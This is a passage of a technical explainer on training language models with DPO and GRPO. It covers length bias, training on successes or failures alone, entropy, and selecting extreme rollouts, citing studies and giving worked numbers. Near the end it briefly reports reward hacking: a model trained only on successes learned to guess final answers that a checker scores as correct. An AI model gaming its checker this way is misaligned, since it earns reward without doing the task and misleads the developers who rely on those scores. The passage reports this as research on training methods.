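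A filter that checks only the most extreme pair discards the whole prompt when that pair fails. But five answers form ten pairs, and the one with the widest score margin within the length limit may work nearly as well. DCRM makes a similar trade-off by dividing the score margin by a measure of distance.

Another remedy changes the loss. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probability ratios of all the tokens in an answer. The *Limite 1B* (2026) report uses their mean instead:

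$$\bar h(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and y_{<t} is the text before token t. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in a chosen answer of 500 tokens and a rejected one of 100. The summed increases are 5 and 1, so the ordinary DPO loss falls even though the model has learned nothing that distinguishes the answers. With means, the increases are equal and the implicit margin stays at zero. Because a mean is much smaller than a sum, β has to be larger. *Limite 1B* uses a β of 5, which for a 300-token answer corresponds to about 0.017 in ordinary DPO.

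Dividing by length also changes how strongly training pushes on each token. In this pair, each token of the short rejected answer gets a push five times as strong as each token of the chosen one. The division removes an arithmetic advantage of length, but the chosen answers in the data are still longer, so the model can still learn to write more as a shortcut.

A length penalty targets that shortcut directly, but its strength is hard to set. R-DPO adds a length term to the DPO loss. In the *BA-DPO* experiments, it removed 77 to 89% of the extra length but overcorrected, so the models favoured the shorter answer when the two differed in length. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which repeated DPO over several rounds, R-DPO shortened answers by only 6%, from an average length of 1,709 to 1,613. Subtracting a length penalty from the scores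 shortened answers by 1%.

These remedies are hard to assess because the evaluation can have the same bias. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the *BA-DPO* experiments, the judge ranked the training methods exactly in order of answer length. A method that shortens answers will look worse to such a judge even if the answers lose nothing of value.

Formatting and other habits are harder to filter, because a developer would first have to know which ones matter. Before training, the developer can check the pairs with little compute by using the classifiers of Curci and colleagues and of Wang, Chen and colleagues. If a simple model can pick out the chosen answers from surface features alone, the policy can too. The data aren't necessarily bad in that case, since a feature like a missing final answer can be a real fault, but the developer then knows which pairs to read.

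## What is learned from successes alone, failures alone, or only the extremes in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning works most reliably when a model trains on both its successes and its failures. Training on failures alone improves some strong mathematics models a surprising amount but damages others. Training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts can save a lot of time and loses little, because the middle rollouts have little weight in training.

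### How a group of rollouts becomes a training signal

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning samples new rollouts throughout training. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each prompt, the model writes a group of n rollouts and a scorer gives each one a score rᵢ. GRPO turns the scores into weights:

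$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's scores and σ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive weight and lowers it for every token in a rollout with a negative weight. A rule called clipping stops the update for a token once its probability has moved too far from what it was when the model generated the rollout.

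In mathematics and programming, the scorer is often an automatic checker that marks each rollout correct or incorrect. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share p of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets a weight of √((1−p)/p) and each incorrect one gets −√(p/(1−p)). Each rollout with the rarer outcome therefore gets a larger weight in absolute value. With one correct rollout in eight, the correct one gets 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. With seven correct in eight, each correct one gets 0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65.

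If all eight rollouts have the same score, every weight is zero. The model then learns nothing from the prompt, whether it solved the problem every time or never.

### Training on one kind of rollout

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested what a model learns from correct and incorrect rollouts separately. They trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. They gave correct rollouts a weight of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and used only one kind in each training run. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

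| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

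Training only on incorrect solutions brought pass@1 on MATH within a point of GRPO's and preserved the starting model's pass@256. Training only on correct solutions gave a similar pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. Even with four attempts per problem, the starting model outperformed the model trained only on correct solutions, at 83.7% against 81.6%.

The MATH results are the most reliable because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and AMC23 has only 40. Differences in pass@256 on these two tests amount to a few problems, and with 256 attempts some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

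Zhu and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the second model, Qwen3-4B. Training on failures alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on. GRPO reached 93.9%, while training on successes alone brought no improvement. Failures were probably enough because the model already had the ability and only had to stop doing something worse.

When the model trained only on failures, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, which did not happen when successes kept a tenth of their usual weight.

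### Why failures preserve alternatives

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how one update changes the probabilities of the next token. In an invented example, a model can start a problem with a wrong method or with one of two correct ones. The table shows how a single full-sized step changes the probability of each.

| | Wrong method | Correct method X | Correct method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
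| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After rewarding a rollout that used X | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| After penalising a rollout that used the wrong method | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Consider a model that can try two correct methods, X and Y, or a wrong one. Rewarding X lowers the probability of every other method, including Y. Penalising the wrong method raises the probabilities of X and Y in proportion to their current values. Over many updates, rewards concentrate the model on the solutions it happened to sample, while penalties allow it to keep using others.

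The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly in success-only training and stayed near its starting level in failure-only training. Entropy under GRPO was in between.

However, the argument about single updates is incomplete, because both kinds of training have the same goal. The probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer add up to one, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. In the example, the average update over many rollouts is the same for both, with logit changes of −0.24 for the wrong method, +0.18 for X and +0.06 for Y. With unlimited rollouts and very small steps, success-only and failure-only training would produce the same model.

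The observed difference must therefore come from practical limits, such as having only eight rollouts per problem and using each batch for several updates. Suppose the model has learned to use only correct methods, X 75% of the time and Y 25%. Failure-only training then stops because there are no failures to learn from, while success-only training keeps pushing the model towards whichever method it has just sampled. These pushes cancel on average, but random drift can still eliminate one of the methods. The results may therefore depend on factors such as the number of rollouts and the size of the updates.

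### One kind alone can damage a model

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment with three models and a different set of mathematics problems. They compared DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with training on only successes or only failures, running each for 300 steps.

- For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, successes alone and failures alone both helped, but less than the two together. Failure-only training matched DAPO on pass@32 but did not beat it.
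- For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model, training on one kind alone reduced accuracy, and the damage grew as training continued.
- For Qwen3-8B-Base, success-only training led the model to guess final answers without working them out. Failure-only training made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

Learning only from penalties can lead to the garbled text because penalties take probability away from whatever the model wrote without favouring any particular replacement, so over time some of that probability can shift to nonsensical tokens. The guessing can arise when a model learns only from rewards, since a checker that scores only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound solution. Success-only training also made responses shorter and shorter.

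Tang and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, found that success-only training lowered entropy and failure-only training kept it high. They also counted how many short word sequences in new rollouts had appeared in earlier correct ones. Success-only training reused the most sequences, and failure-only training produced the most entirely new ones.

The starting model probably explains much of the disagreement about failure-only training. Zhu and colleagues used models that were already strong in mathematics, and the one model in the later study that improved on failures alone had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics beforehand. The training set-ups also differed. Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 updates instead of four, which changes the model more on the same rollouts and could make training on only successes or only failures less stable.

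Both studies still favour giving failures more weight than successes. In tests by Tang and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a success-to-failure ratio of one to two worked best. They also tried the earlier study's one-to-ten ratio on all three models, and it beat DAPO by an average of 0.8 to 1.2 points over five benchmarks. Failures should not dominate for too long, though, because heavier penalties widened the gap between the token probabilities that the training and sampling software calculated for the same model, and this mismatch can make training collapse.

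### A different account of entropy

Gu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about entropy, with successes sustaining it and failures reducing it. But they never removed either kind of rollout. They started from fixed weights of +1 and −1 and changed how the weights depend on p, the share of the group that is correct:

$$a_{\text{correct}}=\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{\beta_+},\qquad a_{\text{incorrect}}=-\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{\beta_-}$$

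Setting both exponents to 0 gives the fixed weights, and setting both to 0.5 gives GRPO. The researchers first raised one exponent at a time to 0.5. Raising only the exponent for successes kept entropy higher than under the fixed weights and increased Qwen3-4B's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 53.7 to 55.3. Raising only the exponent for failures pushed entropy below its fixed-weight level and increased the average to 54.5. GRPO, which raises both, reached 56.5.

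The two accounts are consistent because the effect of each adjustment depends on which rollouts gain weight. Adjusting the successes gives more weight to a rare success on a hard problem and less to the many successes on an easy one. A rare success tends to be text to which the model assigns low probability, so rewarding it spreads probability out, while rewarding common successes mostly reinforces the output that is already most likely. Adjusting the failures shifts weight from common mistakes to rare ones. Lowering the probability of an unlikely mistake makes the most likely output even more likely, as in the earlier softmax example.

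Results for individual tokens support this reading. Tang and colleagues found that entropy rose when they gave extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct rollouts or likely tokens in incorrect ones, and fell when they gave it to likely tokens in correct rollouts or unlikely tokens in incorrect ones. So the effect on entropy depends on both how likely the token was and whether the answer was correct.

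High entropy isn't a goal in itself. When Gu and colleagues added an entropy bonus to training with fixed weights, entropy rose, but accuracy stayed below that of training with adjusted successes. The model also did not solve more of the problems on which all its rollouts had failed.

AsymGRPO sets separate exponents for successes and failures. With 0.9 for successes and 0.4 for failures, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.4, compared with 58.8 for the best competing method. Raising the failure exponent to 0.5 lowered the average to 56.6, so the narrow lead may be partly due to tuning. The gain over plain GRPO was more consistent, at 2.1 to 2.9 points across three models.

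All three studies support using both successful and failed rollouts, and none found that penalising failures is useless. Training on successes alone had a narrowing effect in both studies that tested for it. Training on failures alone is enough only for some models and for limited training, and successes do not always lower entropy.

### Training on the extremes of a group

A developer can also keep both kinds of rollout but train on only part of each group. Generating rollouts is easy to parallelize, while updating the model needs much more memory. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Updates ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU, although generation was still becoming more efficient at several hundred. They therefore generate n rollouts per prompt and train only on the subset of m whose scores have the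 largest variance.

The best subset always consists of some of the highest scores and some of the lowest. If it contained a score below its mean while an even lower one was left out, swapping the two would increase the variance. The same holds above the mean. The algorithm therefore has only m + 1 subsets to check:

1. Sort the rollouts by score.
2. For each k from 0 to m, take the k highest and the m − k lowest.
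3. Keep the subset with the largest variance.
4. Calculate the GRPO weights from the mean and standard deviation of that subset.

Take eight rollouts with scores 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and let m be 4.

| Highest scores taken | Subset | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.152 |
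| 4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.032 |

The algorithm keeps the rollouts with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The four it drops would have had little influence, because their GRPO weights in the full group (−0.08 twice and 0.23 twice) make up about 10% of the total in absolute value. Dropping them halves the compute needed for the update.

The split need not be even. If one rollout scores 0, two score 0.9 and five score 1.0, the best four are the 0 and three of the 1.0s. With binary scores and enough rollouts of each kind, the best subset is half correct and half incorrect. The rule doesn't pick extremes in that case, because all failures have the same score.

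### How much time it saves

Xu and colleagues measured how long training took to reach 99% of ordinary GRPO's best accuracy. On a single GPU, their method was 1.8 to 3.0 times as fast as a baseline that generated fewer rollouts and trained on all of them. The four settings tested covered grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and chemistry. The 3.0 figure is partly due to an uneven comparison, since the baseline in that setting trained on 8 rollouts per prompt and their method on 16. On eight GPUs, both methods generated 512 rollouts per prompt, and training on 128 of them was 1.7 times as fast as training on all 512, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The final accuracy was often higher too.

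In one of these settings, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the researchers compared ways of choosing the subset. Maximizing the variance of the scores worked better than choosing at random, taking evenly spaced scores or taking only the highest scores. The comparison with the highest scores is weaker evidence about learning from successes than it seems. If the weights are computed from the subset's own mean, they are all zero when every score is perfect, so the model learns nothing from that subset.

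In the same setting, the best number of rollouts was around 64, and results got worse beyond 128. This resembles what Xiao and colleagues saw with DPO, but the cause is at least partly different, because the comparison was by training time and very large groups took longer to generate. The decline therefore doesn't show that more extreme rollouts made each update worse.

### Later versions

*Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same selection to image generation. Training on the 12 images out of 24 whose scores had the greatest variance worked better than training on all 24. The researchers then moved the selection into the generation process, in which the model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At two points in this process, the method predicts each finished image from its current state, scores the prediction and stops generating the less useful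 candidates.

Starting with 48 images and finishing 12 raised the training reward from 23.3 to 24.0, and scores from other reward models also rose. The score on GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their descriptions, rose only from 0.719 to 0.726. Ge and colleagues report a speed-up of 1.26 times, or 1.41 times when starting with 24 images. Their operation counts fell by 26% and 41%, which implies speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.70 times.

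Generating rollouts only to discard them can be wasteful for language models that write long chains of reasoning. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, found that generation took at least half of the training time even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method selects prompts instead of rollouts. It samples a few rollouts for every prompt, generates more for the prompts whose scores vary most, and trains on every rollout. It reached the same accuracy as GRPO with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts in mathematics and 1.49 times fewer in programming.

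However, this method can misjudge a problem from its first few rollouts. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, four initial rollouts will all fail 66% of the time. There would then be no variance, and the method would move on, even though a rare success on such a problem is especially informative.

Score variance also can't distinguish between rollouts with the same score. In *Learn from the Gap*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the wording of rollouts that have equal weights and remove near-duplicates. A rollout with a middling score can stay if its text is different enough. The method also generates fewer rollouts in later passes when it has been removing many. On two sets of geometry problems with images, it made training 2.07 times as fast on average and raised average accuracy on visual reasoning tests by about 1.6%. Some of the benefit attributed to extremes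 may come from removing redundant rollouts.

### Why extremes may be safer here than in DPO

Best-against-worst pairs from large pools made DPO worse in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, possibly because the lowest-scoring answers were broken text. Binary scores offer some protection against this. Suppose 32 of 64 rollouts are wrong and one of those is garbled. A reward model would probably rank the garbled one last, so best-against-worst selection would use it as the rejected answer. A checker gives all 32 the same score, so if the developer keeps eight of them at random, the garbled one is included only a quarter of the time, and it is then one of eight failures rather than the only rejected answer.

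This protection weakens when scores have several parts. Xu and colleagues also gave points for correct formatting, so a garbled rollout could score lower than an ordinary wrong answer.

Automatic checkers probably also make fewer errors than learned scorers, and they don't favour long or well-formatted answers. Zhu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both say that checkers reduce reward hacking, but neither team measured the effect. The guessing model in Tang and colleagues' experiments shows that a checker of final answers can still reward the wrong behaviour.

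Fresh samples help because training then mainly penalizes text that the model currently writes. Once the model stops producing a certain kind of broken answer, that kind no longer appears in the groups, and the penalty ends. In DPO, a rejected answer stays in the data even after the model has become very unlikely to write it. But fresh sampling can also spread an exploit from one batch to the next, as can happen in repeated rounds of DPO.

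Selecting extremes also worked in the image experiments, where the argument about checkers doesn't apply because the reward models were learned. But Ge and colleagues trained on between an eighth and a half of each starting group, a much milder selection than the single best and worst of 200 answers.
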